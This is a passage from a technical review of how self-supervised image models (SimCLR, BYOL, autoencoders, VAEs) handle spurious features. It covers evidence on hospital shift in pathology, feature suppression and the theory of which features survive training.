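With the head trained only on labels from the three training hospitals, Shi and colleagues' supervised network reached 80.1% at the test hospital, compared with 70.8% for the benchmark's own supervised network. Both used DenseNet-121 and the same training objective. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to giving their supervised network the same augmentations as the self-supervised methods.

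This decision greatly affects the conclusion. The self-supervised methods also averaged 80.1% with source heads. Compared with the benchmark's supervised network, they would have appeared to gain 9 points from training without labels, even though supervised learning with the same augmentations did equally well. Random colour changes resemble differences in dyeing, so they discourage a network from relying on the feature that varies between hospitals.

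A recent supervised run supports the same conclusion. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on Camelyon17 with random flips as the only augmentation. It reached 96.6% on new patches from the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% on the two held-out hospitals. Besides using different augmentation from Shi and colleagues, this run chose its final network using patches from the training hospitals, while they used patches from the fourth hospital. For FMoW, Shi and colleagues likewise chose settings by worst-region accuracy on later images. Their source heads therefore had some indirect help from shifted data.

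Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, compared methods across several datasets and kinds of shift. Pretraining and augmentation often helped, but the best method varied with the dataset and shift. The reversal between Camelyon17 and FMoW fits that pattern.

### Evidence since 2025

As of late 2026, no one appears to have repeated Shi and colleagues' comparison on the adjusted datasets. The nearest new result for autoencoders comes from *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), which tested Chroma-VAE, a method that divides a VAE's representation into parts to isolate the shortcut. On Camelyon17, Chroma-VAE reached 74.5% accuracy at the unseen hospitals, compared with about 81.7% for ordinary supervised training. Its accuracy on the training distribution was also low, at 82.6%. *Shortcut Invariance* suggests that dividing the representation works poorly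 when the shortcut is a subtle difference in appearance spread over the whole image. Since Chroma-VAE is a specialised method, this is only indirect evidence about ordinary VAEs.

Most newer work on hospital differences concerns pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tissue images, usually without diagnostic labels. Training without labels has not stopped these models from encoding which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the medical centre from the representation with 93–99% accuracy for all but one model. Errors in identifying the cancer type tended to come from confusing an image with others from the same centre.

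Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the tests to 20 models and 34 medical centres, and found robustness problems in every model. They measured whether an image's nearest neighbours in the representation share its biology or its hospital. Models pretrained on more data tended to do better. Correcting the images and representations for differences between centres reduced the resulting errors but did not eliminate them. Analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples. Shi and colleagues had built the same situation into hospitals 1 and 2.

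These findings are consistent with the high target-head accuracies on Camelyon17, because a representation can encode both which hospital an image came from and whether it shows tumour tissue. They also help explain why the source heads are less accurate.

*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) comes closest to Shi and colleagues' design. It varies the association between medical centre and label, measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the absolute value of r when both variables have two values. It uses several foundation models to classify whole slides instead of patches. Accuracy fell steadily as the association grew, across models and datasets. Two models, CONCH and KEEP, were notably robust on a collection of breast cancer slides even when the association was strong. Both learned from images paired with text, a form of human description that SimCLR, BYOL and autoencoders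 don't use.

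## Which features survive when two views are matched

Augmentation influences what a network learns because it determines which properties usually survive in both views. Pathology models trained without diagnostic labels still encode which hospital an image came from, and two-view training may partly explain why. A laboratory's dyes colour the whole patch, so a network can use colour to match two crops of it. SimCLR's colour distortion is meant to disrupt this kind of shortcut.

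The network may not learn every feature the views share, because an easy one can keep a harder one out of the representation. Researchers call this feature suppression. In the supervised examples so far, both features predicted the label. With SimCLR, one feature can suppress another even if the two are unrelated to each other, because both help to tell one photograph from the rest.

### Digits, random bits and unequal sizes

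Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested this with images that let them control how strongly the features competed. For one dataset, they laid a handwritten digit over each ImageNet photograph, copying it to nine fixed positions so that most crops would contain it. They varied the number of different digit images. With only a few, many photographs share the same digit, so it helps little in matching views, but with many, the digit nearly identifies the photograph.

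As the number of digit images grew, a linear classifier on SimCLR's backbone became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. Changing the batch size or projection head had almost no effect on this trade-off. A supervised ResNet-50 trained on the same images with ImageNet labels was about equally accurate regardless of the number of digit images.

Chen, Luo and Li also gave each image a random number, wrote it in binary, and added one input channel per bit alongside the red, green and blue channels. The augmentations changed only the colours, so both views of an image had the same number. The number was unrelated to the image's content but ideal for matching views. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make SimCLR's backbone ignore the colour channels completely. The damage was similar on MNIST and ImageNet, while a VAE was affected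 much less.

A short calculation shows why so few bits are enough. In a batch of N images, the expected number of other images with the same n-bit number is

(N − 1) / 2ⁿ.

In a batch of 1,024, the expected number of other images that share a given image's random number is about 1 with 10 bits and 0.03 with 15 bits, so 15 bits alone would identify a view's partner about 97% of the time. A larger batch makes the task harder again, but the batch must double for each extra bit. Chen, Luo and Li point out that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

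Other contrastive losses did not prevent the damage, and neither did a method that compares each view with a stored queue of earlier images. A lower temperature helped slightly but also reduced accuracy when there were no random bits.

BYOL doesn't push images apart, so this calculation doesn't apply to it directly. But Chen, Luo and Li report that BYOL also suffered from feature suppression in preliminary experiments with random bits. They give no figures and leave a proper study of such methods to future work. Still, the result suggests that BYOL can be vulnerable to other shortcuts even though it resists the colour shortcut better.

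The clearest measurements come from images of two handwritten digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide and 112 tall. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. After pretraining a ResNet-18, Chen, Luo and Li trained a linear classifier to recognise a digit of the smaller size shown alone. These were its accuracies:

| Width of the other digit in pretraining | Supervised | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | Untrained network |
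|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
| 40 pixels | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 16.6% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 70 pixels | 99.1% | 74.5% | 19.8% | 16.9% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

At τ = 0.2, SimCLR's accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, barely above an untrained network's. Its accuracy on the other digit stayed at or above 98.7%. The supervised network used the same random crops and still reached 99.0% on the small digit, so the crops can't have removed all the information about it.

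The difference in digit size is the more likely cause of the fall. The square around an 80-pixel digit covers about half the canvas, so almost any crop contains part of the digit. The square around a 20-pixel digit covers 3%, and many crops miss it. Crowding doesn't explain the fall, because in a related experiment with digits of equal size, SimCLR's accuracy stayed at about 99% with up to eight digits on the canvas.

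This matters for photographs of birds, where the background usually fills more of the image than the bird does. But results on digits may not carry over to birds, and Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their datasets aren't fully realistic. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) describes a newer experiment with a similarly artificial shortcut, a different watermark added to the corner of each CIFAR-10 image. SimCLR's loss quickly dropped to zero with the watermarks and fell much more slowly without them.

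The evidence from ordinary images is less precise. *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) concludes that contrastive representations rely more on colour and contain less information about shape than supervised ones. *CytoNet* (2025) reports that SimCLR, trained on microscope images of the human brain, grouped patches by tissue structure and blood vessels, often mixing different brain areas. That comparison shows only four reference patches, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

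### Why a perfect solution can omit a feature

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that feature suppression can occur even at the lowest possible value of the InfoNCE loss, the type of loss SimCLR uses. Suppression therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training stopped too early.

Under their strict definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its outputs is the same for every value of that feature. If an encoder suppresses colour, for example, red and blue images produce the same distribution of outputs, so no classifier could recover the colour from them. An encoder distinguishes a feature if different values always produce separate sets of outputs. Many real encoders fall between these extremes.

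Under the assumptions of Proposition 1, some encoders that reach the minimum loss suppress a given feature and others distinguish it. The proof constructs an encoder that outputs only one feature, such as colour. Two views of an image then produce identical outputs, which is the best possible match. If colours vary evenly, the outputs for different images also spread evenly over the sphere of possible outputs, which is the best possible separation. An encoder that outputs only shape achieves the same loss, so better optimisation can't guarantee that a network learns both.

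The proposition makes the strong assumptions that the features are independent, that there are infinitely many other images to compare with, and that each feature varies evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the output. A feature with two values, such as land or water, can't cover a sphere, so an encoder that recorded only the type of background wouldn't reach the minimum. The exact appearance of the background is more likely to meet this last assumption. The proposition also shows only that suppression is possible, not which solution training will find.

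Robinson and colleagues proved that when all the images in a comparison share a feature, any encoder that minimises the loss on such comparisons suppresses that feature (Proposition 2). If every image is red, for example, colour can't help to pick out a view's partner. Choosing similar images for comparison could therefore force a network to learn new features, but it could also make the network drop features it had relied on before.

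*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition that is much easier to satisfy. Suppression occurs if at least one feature on a given list cannot be recovered exactly by a linear function of the representation. By this definition, almost every real network suppresses something, and a feature counts as suppressed even if it is present but only a nonlinear classifier could read it. The small digit's 20.3% accuracy therefore counts as suppression for Wu and colleagues. It does not for Robinson and colleagues, because guessing among ten digits would give 10%. Comparing it with the untrained network's 16.5% is more informative than applying either definition.

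### Changing the difficulty of the matching task

Robinson and colleagues tested their theory on Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature dataset. Each image has one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures, with 100 images for each of the 1,000 combinations. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders on it, varying the difficulty of the matching task, and used linear classifiers to measure how well each encoder represented the three features.

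Researchers made matching harder by lowering the temperature or by hard negative sampling, which selects more comparison images that the network already represents as similar. Easy matching produced encoders that represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Harder matching improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. The results for the two digits fit this pattern, since lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raised accuracy on the suppressed digit from 20.3% to 39.9%.

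Robinson and colleagues saw the same trade-off on STL-digits, which combines handwritten digits with photographs of objects. When matching was too easy, a linear classifier recognised the objects less well from the pretrained network's features than from those of a randomly initialised network, so pretraining had removed usable information.

Across the 33 Trifeature encoders, those with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. This correlation could come from the choice of temperature. The researchers trained the encoders at different temperatures but calculated every loss at 0.5, which gave an advantage to encoders trained near 0.5. Training at high temperatures also favoured colour. The correlation therefore doesn't show that shape gets worse as the loss falls within a single training run.

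To avoid the trade-off, Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification. It changes the encoder's output vectors instead of the images. For each view, it moves the partner's vector away by a distance ε and moves the vectors of other images closer by the same distance. This amounts to subtracting ε from the partner's similarity and adding ε to every other similarity:

−log [ exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) / ( exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σᵢ exp((sᵢ + ε)/τ) ) ],

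where s⁺ is the similarity to the partner and sᵢ the similarity to another image i. Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one.

Suppose a view has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner and 0.5 with one other image, and τ = 0.1. The ordinary loss is about 0.05, so further training can reduce it only slightly. With ε = 0.1, the similarities become 0.7 and 0.6 and the loss rises to 0.31. The network now benefits from finding another difference between the two images, while the ordinary loss still rewards the difference it already uses.

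On Trifeature, this improved accuracy for colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains elsewhere were smaller. The table gives the best result among the values of ε tested for MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that keeps a queue of earlier images for comparison. For the lung scans, Robinson and colleagues used a variant designed for medical images.

| Test | Ordinary loss | With implicit feature modification |
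|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| STL10 accuracy | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes | 80.4% | 81.1% |
| Lung function from scans (share of variance explained) | 0.566 | 0.615 |

The gain was largest for lung function, and some other medical outcomes showed no statistically significant improvement. On STL-digits, the method only slightly improved recognition of the suppressed objects. None of these tests measured worst-group accuracy under a spurious correlation, so they don't show that the method would improve classification of waterbirds pictured on land. The method also doesn't identify which features it has weakened.

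Later researchers have tried other remedies. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) trains several encoders in stages and joins their representations, so features learned at one stage remain available after the next. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a paper on audio, describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that compares each example with others in its cluster. The method uses the idea behind Proposition 2, since examples in a cluster already share the features the encoder has learned.

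### Can the linear head explain the disagreement?

Shi and colleagues say Robinson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about contrastive methods because they didn't consider linear head bias. That bias did hide SimCLR's advantage on MNIST-CIFAR.

But this explanation doesn't fit the data that Robinson and colleagues used. Trifeature contains every combination of colour, shape and texture equally often, so knowing the colour doesn't help a classifier predict the shape. The linear heads were trained on these same images, so they were already balanced. In STL-digits, the researchers chose the digit for each photograph at random, so the head had no correlation to learn there either. Retraining the heads on shifted data would have made little difference. When these heads failed to recognise shape, the representation must have lacked shape information in a form that a linear classifier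 could use.

The two conclusions also conflict less than suggested by Shi and colleagues, whose study compared self-supervised with supervised backbones. Robinson and colleagues compared contrastive encoders with one another and asked whether any of them suppressed features. SimCLR can lose part of a feature and still keep more of it than a supervised network does, as happened on the coloured shapes at complete correlation.

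It is still unclear why suppression was so much stronger in one set of experiments. The number of possible colours or digits is one candidate. An easy feature with more values identifies an image more precisely, and Trifeature has ten colours, while Shi and colleagues used two digits in one dataset and three colours in the other. But they also used smaller batches, which need less information for matching:

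| Dataset | Images per batch | Bits needed to find the partner | Bits from the easy feature's category | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature | 512 | 10.0 | 3.3 (colour) | 6.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 128 | 8.0 | 1.0 (digit) | 7.0 |
| Coloured shapes | 64 | 7.0 | 1.6 (colour) | 5.4 |

The number of values doesn't seem to explain suppression on its own. If it did, suppression should have been strongest on Trifeature, where the easy feature left the least to learn, yet SimCLR represented shape well there. These figures count only categories, though, and the exact handwriting of a digit or shade of a colour may supply further information.

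Augmentation could account for part of the difference between the STL-digits and MNIST-CIFAR results. Separate cropping in MNIST-CIFAR kept part of the object in every view. In STL-digits, nine copies of the digit covered the photograph, so a crop could easily contain a whole digit but only a fragment of the object. Augmentation can't explain the results on coloured images, because both teams removed colour changes from their augmentations there.

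The networks and settings differed as well. Robinson and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and deliberately included settings that made matching easy, with a default temperature of 0.5. Shi and colleagues used small convolutional networks and searched for good settings, but their lists of chosen settings for the synthetic datasets don't include the temperature. Temperature may be the best explanation for the different results, because it strongly affected both Trifeature and the two digits. A direct test would be to train supervised and self-supervised networks on Trifeature at several correlation strengths, then fit source and balanced heads to each.

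### The most stable directions

The features in the experiments so far were described as easy, large or dominant. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact criterion based on how stable a property is from one view to another.

The analysis considers an idealised objective in which the network turns each view into k numbers, and training makes the numbers for two views of the same image agree as closely as possible. Over the whole dataset, each number must have mean zero and variance one, and no two numbers may be correlated. These constraints, called whitening, prevent the network from giving every image the same output or repeating one feature k times.

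In this analysis, a direction is any function ψ of a single view that satisfies the same constraints. Its stability λ is the correlation between its values in two views of the same image. A stability of 1 means the two values always match, and 0 means they are uncorrelated. Luthra and colleagues proved that the best possible network keeps the k most stable directions and discards the rest.

Labels play no part in this choice. To find out what it means for a two-class task, let η(x) be the probability of one class minus the probability of the other, given a view x. The overlap between the task and a direction is βⱼ = E[η(x)ψⱼ(x)], and the amount of the task that the representation captures is

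B = β₁² + β₂² + … + βₖ².

B ranges from 0 to 1. With many labelled examples, a classifier that assigns each image to the class whose average representation is nearer to the image's own has an error of at most about 1 − B.

Suppose that photographs of birds have three directions, with invented stabilities of 0.95 for the background, 0.90 for the lighting and 0.60 for the part of bird type that the background doesn't predict. Crops usually show some background but sometimes miss the bird. A network with two outputs keeps the background and the lighting because their total agreement is 1.85, compared with 1.55 for the background and the bird.

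Now suppose that bird type is unrelated to the lighting but has correlation r with the background. If the whole photograph determines the label, each direction contributes its stability times its squared correlation with the label. The background contributes 0.95r², and the bird direction contributes 0.60(1 − r²).

| Correlation r | B with two outputs | B with three outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
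| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At r = 0.9, which corresponds to 95% agreement, the network with two outputs contains no information about the bird beyond what the background reveals, even though it seems to capture most of the task. On test images with unrelated backgrounds, even a balanced head could only guess. The third output adds just 0.11 to B on the biased data, but it makes an otherwise useless backbone useful for minority groups. A high B on biased data is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

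Different augmentations would change the result. If random changes lowered the background's stability to 0.50, the network with two outputs would keep the lighting and the bird.

This account also clarifies Proposition 1, in which Robinson and colleagues assumed that every view identifies its image exactly, so all the features in their proof have a stability of 1. Luthra and colleagues require the last direction kept to be more stable than the first one dropped. When directions are equally stable, the objective doesn't determine which survives, so that depends on the training process.

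Random bits are an extreme case because augmentation never changes them. A set of n independent bits gives 2ⁿ − 1 uncorrelated yes-or-no functions, such as whether the first bit is 1 or whether the first two bits differ, and all of them have a stability of 1. Seven bits give 127 such functions, enough to fill the 64 outputs that Chen, Luo and Li used for CIFAR-10 with functions that carry no information about the picture. SimCLR has a different loss, and a network may not learn all these functions, but the calculation suggests why adding a few bits can do disproportionate damage.

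### How well stability predicts real representations

Luthra and colleagues tested their account on CelebA, treating 40 facial attributes as separate tasks. They trained networks on CelebA with W-MSE and VICReg, both of which constrain outputs in ways related to whitening, and also examined three networks that other researchers had pretrained on ImageNet without labels. The captured amount B varied widely between attributes. With a moderate number of directions, it approached 1 for the best-preserved attributes, but the average over all 40 was lower. Trained networks generally captured more than untrained ones.

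The most direct test of the theory compared two estimates of B for each attribute, one from the full representation and one from only the directions that the researchers had identified as stable using pairs of unlabelled views. For the networks pretrained on ImageNet, the median difference between the estimates was below 0.05. The agreement was nearly exact for the networks trained on CelebA, but this is weaker evidence because the selected directions covered almost the whole representation. Attributes with a higher B were also easier to classify from a few labelled examples, as the theory predicts. Luthra and colleagues found the same general pattern on two datasets of synthetic shapes.

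These experiments don't test robustness to spurious features. The researchers balanced the two classes for each attribute, but this doesn't remove correlations between attributes. After balancing blond and non-blond hair, for example, most of the blond people would still be women. The captured amount for hair colour could then include information about gender, just as B for bird type included the background in the invented example.

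The theory also describes a perfectly trained network with whitened outputs, and the tests didn't include SimCLR, BYOL or SimSiam. An appendix extends the analysis to a simplified version of BYOL and SimSiam, but SimCLR may behave differently. A simulation by Wu and colleagues gives some reason for caution. They generated points with two coordinates that determined the class and 16 that were noise, then made views by adding a little more noise to all 18. A classifier on SimCLR's representation was 58.0% accurate, close to guessing, compared with 85.3% for their own method.

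If stability alone determined which features survive, SimCLR should have done better. The added noise had a variance of 1. The first informative coordinate had a variance of well over 100, so its correlation between views was about 0.99. Each noise coordinate had a variance of 5 and a correlation of about 0.83. The most useful information was therefore also the most stable, yet the classifier could use little of it from SimCLR's representation. This was a single run with a small network, so poor training might be the cause.

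If stability determines much of what survives, changing how the views are made should change the representation. Alkhalefi, Leontidis and Zhong (2025), in *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, tested this by replacing two views of one photograph with two photographs of the same kind of object. Two views of one truck usually share the road behind it and the stickers on its door, which photographs of two different trucks may not. They selected 29,359 pairs from 187 ImageNet classes by hand and compared them with an equal number of ordinary pairs from the same classes. Pretraining on different photographs gave better results on new datasets for both contrastive and non-contrastive methods, and SimCLR improved the most.

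Choosing such pairs requires knowing which photographs show the same kind of object, so the training is no longer label-free in the usual sense. The method would also work less well on a biased dataset. If 95% of waterbirds appear over water, two waterbirds chosen at random have the same type of background about 90% of the time, so the network can still use the water to match them. Each pair would have to combine a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land, which requires knowing the background in each photograph as well as the class.

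## What autoencoders keep and why it is hard to use

An autoencoder favours features that change many pixels by a large amount, such as a lake behind a bird, whether or not they are related to the label, while two-view methods favour features that stay the same between views.

### Colour and shape in a linear autoencoder

The simplest autoencoder has a linear encoder and a linear decoder. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) starts from this case, where the best solution matches that of principal component analysis (PCA). A code of k numbers keeps the k directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest.

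Take invented images with only two measurements, colour with a standard deviation of 3 and shape with a standard deviation of 1. Let r be the correlation between the two measurements. The variances along the two principal directions are then the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix,

5 ± √(16 + 9r²).

A one-number code keeps the direction with the larger variance, and its reconstruction error equals the smaller variance. The last two columns give the code's correlation with shape, first in the training data and then on test images where colour and shape are unrelated.

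| r | Larger variance | Smaller variance | Correlation with shape, training | Correlation with shape, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9.27 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 9.83 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |

At r = 0, the one-number code contains only colour. As r rises, colour accounts for nearly all of the code's apparent improvement as a measure of shape. On the test images, the code's correlation with shape never exceeds 0.11, and a target head can't recover information the code has lost.

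A two-number code keeps both measurements exactly at any r below 1. Each number may mix colour and shape, because the decoder can undo the mixing, but a linear head can undo it too. As r rises, the second number improves the reconstruction less. At r = 0.9 it accounts for 0.17 of a total variance of 10, or less than 2%. It is also slow to learn, because when a linear autoencoder starts from small weights, each direction initially grows at a rate proportional to its variance. At r = 0.9 the second direction therefore grows more than 50 times more slowly than the first.

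### Complete correlation and variation within classes

At r = 1, the shape value is exactly a third of the colour value in every training image. The encoder's second number therefore can't reduce the error, so training doesn't determine what it contains. Whether the encoder can tell shape from colour in an unusual test image depends on its starting weights.

Datasets with complete correlation are usually less extreme, because only the categories match perfectly. In Shi and colleagues' joined images, every 1 appeared with a plane, but the handwriting of the 1 didn't predict what that particular plane looked like. If a fifth of the variance in colour and a fifth of the variance in shape occur within classes, and these variations are unrelated, the correlation between the two measurements is 0.8, even though the categories always match. The variances along the two principal directions are then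 9.66 and 0.34, so keeping a second number would still reduce the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

Cross-entropy doesn't reward an encoder for recording differences within a class, because those differences don't change the label. This may be why Shi and colleagues' autoencoders kept more information about the object than their supervised network did. But learning these differences helps classification only if it teaches the encoder something that also separates the classes. An autoencoder could record the brightness of each plane in detail and still represent the difference between planes and cars badly.

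### Information that a linear head can't read

A linear head can use anything that a linear autoencoder keeps, but it can't always use what a nonlinear autoencoder keeps. Suppose colour and shape are each +1 or −1, and the code contains colour and the product of colour and shape. The decoder can multiply the two entries to recover the shape, so it can reconstruct the image perfectly, just as it could from a code that stored colour and shape separately. But a linear classifier on this code can get the shape right for at most three of the four combinations, and logistic regression on balanced data gives both entries a weight of zero.

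Balestriero and LeCun found a similar ambiguity in trained networks. They trained pairs of ResNet-34 autoencoders on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. One autoencoder in each pair learned only to reconstruct images, while the other also learned from labels through a linear classifier attached to its code. Training with labels didn't affect the reconstruction error, but classification accuracy at a given error could range from 50% to almost 90%. A nonlinear classifier also did much better on the codes trained with labels, so the plain autoencoders' problem was only partly that a linear classifier couldn't read their codes well.

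### Pixel variance and recognition

In photographs, the directions with the most pixel variance can be less useful for recognition than the rest. Balestriero and LeCun removed some of the principal directions from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and trained a supervised ResNet-9 on what remained. Test accuracy was 45% with only the top directions, which explained 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with only the bottom directions, which explained 20%.

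They also calculated how well a linear classifier could fit the labels using only the top k directions. For images without backgrounds, a code about a fifth as long as the input was well suited to classification. For TinyImageNet, the fit improved only in proportion to the code's length, and a perfect match required a code as long as the input. Backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution made the top directions less useful. None of these datasets had a controlled spurious feature, but the effect of backgrounds suggests that an autoencoder would have particular trouble with birds in natural scenes.

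Balestriero and LeCun's autoencoders learned the highest-variance directions first and the more useful ones much later. Reconstructions can therefore look good long before the code is useful for classification, so stopping training when they look good may be too early.

The same ordering can occur in a pretrained network's output. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) applied PCA to the 2,048 outputs of a supervised ImageNet ResNet-50. When the head was trained on the biased Waterbirds data, keeping only the top 20 directions lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 51.3%.

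They then trained a linear autoencoder on the network's outputs, using labels for both bird type and background and resampling the data so that all groups were the same size. The autoencoder's code had one part for the bird, one for the background and one for everything else. A head that used only the bird part reached 78.7% accuracy on the worst group. This time, applying PCA to that part and keeping 20 directions raised accuracy to 81.7%. Variance became a better guide to the core feature only after training with group labels, which ordinary autoencoders don't use.

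### What the VAE's noise and penalty remove

A VAE adds noise to the code before decoding, so small differences between codes are lost. The encoder can spread the codes further apart, but this increases the divergence term.

For a linear VAE, we can calculate how much variance a direction needs for encoding it to be worthwhile. Let λ be the variance along one principal direction, D the error that remains after reconstruction, and σ² the variance of the pixel noise that the decoder assumes. The part of the β-VAE's loss that depends on D is

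D/(2σ²) + (β/2) ln(λ/D), with D no larger than λ.

The first term penalizes the remaining error, and the second penalizes the information in the code. The minimum is at D = βσ² if λ > βσ². Otherwise it is at D = λ, which means encoding nothing about that direction.

If σ² = 0.1 in the colour-and-shape example, an ordinary VAE (β = 1) keeps any direction with a variance above 0.1. At r = 0.9, the second direction has a variance of 0.17, so the VAE keeps it but stores only 0.4 bits about it, compared with 3.3 bits about the first. Raising β to 4 raises the cutoff to 0.4, so the VAE drops the second direction at r = 0.9 but would still keep it at r = 0.5, where its variance is 0.73. A larger β therefore makes the code more vulnerable to a strong correlation, even though the loss never uses the label.

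Using the IWAE wouldn't change the result in this example. Its extra samples help when the encoder's distribution is too simple to describe which codes could have produced an image, but in the linear case an ordinary VAE can describe them exactly. With photographs, the IWAE may keep features that a VAE loses because of this limitation. But its objective still measures how well the code explains the pixels, and doesn't specifically reward making bird type linearly readable.

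### Random bits in a VAE

Reconstruction has one clear advantage over contrastive learning: encoding an easy feature doesn't remove the need to encode the rest of the image. This may explain why random bits affected the VAE in Chen, Luo and Li's experiment far less than the contrastive methods, even at the same model size.

Each bit was repeated at every pixel, so encoding the bits reduces an autoencoder's reconstruction error. However, the bits don't help it reconstruct the digit. Seven independent bits need only seven directions in a linear autoencoder, which would leave 57 free in a code of 64 numbers, but in the whitened two-view objective, combinations of the same seven bits could fill all 64 outputs.

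The VAE result comes from a single chart for MNIST, whose digits have plain backgrounds. Balestriero and LeCun found that reconstruction and classification agree best on images of this kind, so the VAE's advantage may be smaller on photographs. Chen, Luo and Li's experiment also doesn't show how a β-VAE or an IWAE would perform.

### When reconstruction beats matching views

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches mathematically. "Joint embedding" is the paper's term for methods that match the representations of two views, such as SimCLR and BYOL. The analysis used linear networks on data with k important directions and random noise in all the others. The code had k numbers, so the ideal code would keep only the important directions.

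Let v be the variance of a direction in the data and t the variance that augmentation adds to it. With unlimited data, their solutions rank the directions by

- v²/(v + t) for reconstruction
- v/(v + t) for joint embedding

and keep the k highest. The joint-embedding score is the direction's stability between views, as in Luthra and colleagues' analysis. The reconstruction score is that stability multiplied by the variance.

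Suppose shape is the only important direction, with v = 1 and t = 0.25, so it scores 0.8 under both rules. The code can hold only one number. The table shows how much variance the augmentation must add to an irrelevant direction before the code keeps shape instead of that direction.

| Variance of the irrelevant direction | Needed for joint embedding | Needed for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | more than 2.25 | more than 92.25 |
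| 0.25 | more than 0.06 | none |

Joint embedding needs much less help from augmentation than reconstruction does when the irrelevant feature is strong, but reconstruction needs none when that feature is weak. If there is one important direction, the threshold between strong and weak is that direction's variance. If there are several, Van Assel and colleagues use the threshold η²/δ, where η² and δ are the lowest reconstruction and joint-embedding scores, respectively, among the important directions. If the variance of every irrelevant direction is above this threshold, the augmentation doesn't need to be as closely matched for joint embedding as for reconstruction. The reverse is true if every irrelevant variance is below it.

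The formulas also show why the type of noise matters. Balestriero and LeCun proved that adding equal Gaussian noise in every direction doesn't help a linear autoencoder with any classification task. If t is the same in every direction, the direction with the larger variance still has the higher score. Noise can change this order only if it affects irrelevant directions more than important ones, and choosing such noise requires some idea of which directions are irrelevant.

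Van Assel and colleagues proved that supervised learning has no such requirement. With enough examples, it ignores the irrelevant directions whatever the augmentation, because images with the same label contain different noise. This result depends on the noise being unrelated to the label, which isn't true of a spurious feature. The proof therefore doesn't show that more biased data would stop a supervised network from relying on the background.

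### Corrupted images

Van Assel and colleagues also trained deep networks on images from 100 ImageNet classes that they had corrupted at five levels of severity. They compared two non-contrastive methods, BYOL and DINO, and a masked autoencoder, MAE, which learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier at the lowest and highest severity.

| Corruption | BYOL | DINO | MAE |
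|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 66.7% → 58.7% | 68.7% → 60.2% | 64.9% → 46.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 67.2% → 56.4% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 61.6% → 44.8% |
| Zoom blur | 70.1% → 63.8% | 69.4% → 64.9% | 64.1% → 51.3% |

On average, MAE lost 25.1% of its initial accuracy, compared with 12.4% for BYOL and 10.5% for DINO. The comparison with DINO is fairer because MAE and DINO used the same kind of vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, whereas BYOL used a ResNet-50.

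In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, SimCLR's accuracy fell faster under corruption than that of a supervised network trained with the same augmentations. With some corruptions, such as fog and frost, SimCLR's accuracy could fall from about 80% to 40% while the supervised network's stayed fairly stable. Adding the same type of corruption to the augmentations improved SimCLR's results in 67.5% of 80 combinations of corruption and severity, and BYOL's in 60%. With fog at the second-highest severity, it raised SimCLR's accuracy from 49.0% to 67.1%.

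Unlike a spurious feature, a corruption applied to every class alike, such as fog, gives no information about the label, so using it wouldn't help a supervised network classify images. If fog appeared on 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, the network could use it to tell them apart. Severe corruption also hides part of the object, which makes the task harder even for a classifier that doesn't rely on the corruption. SimCLR's faster decline under corruption therefore doesn't contradict Shi and colleagues' finding that it kept more of the core feature when the spurious correlation was complete.

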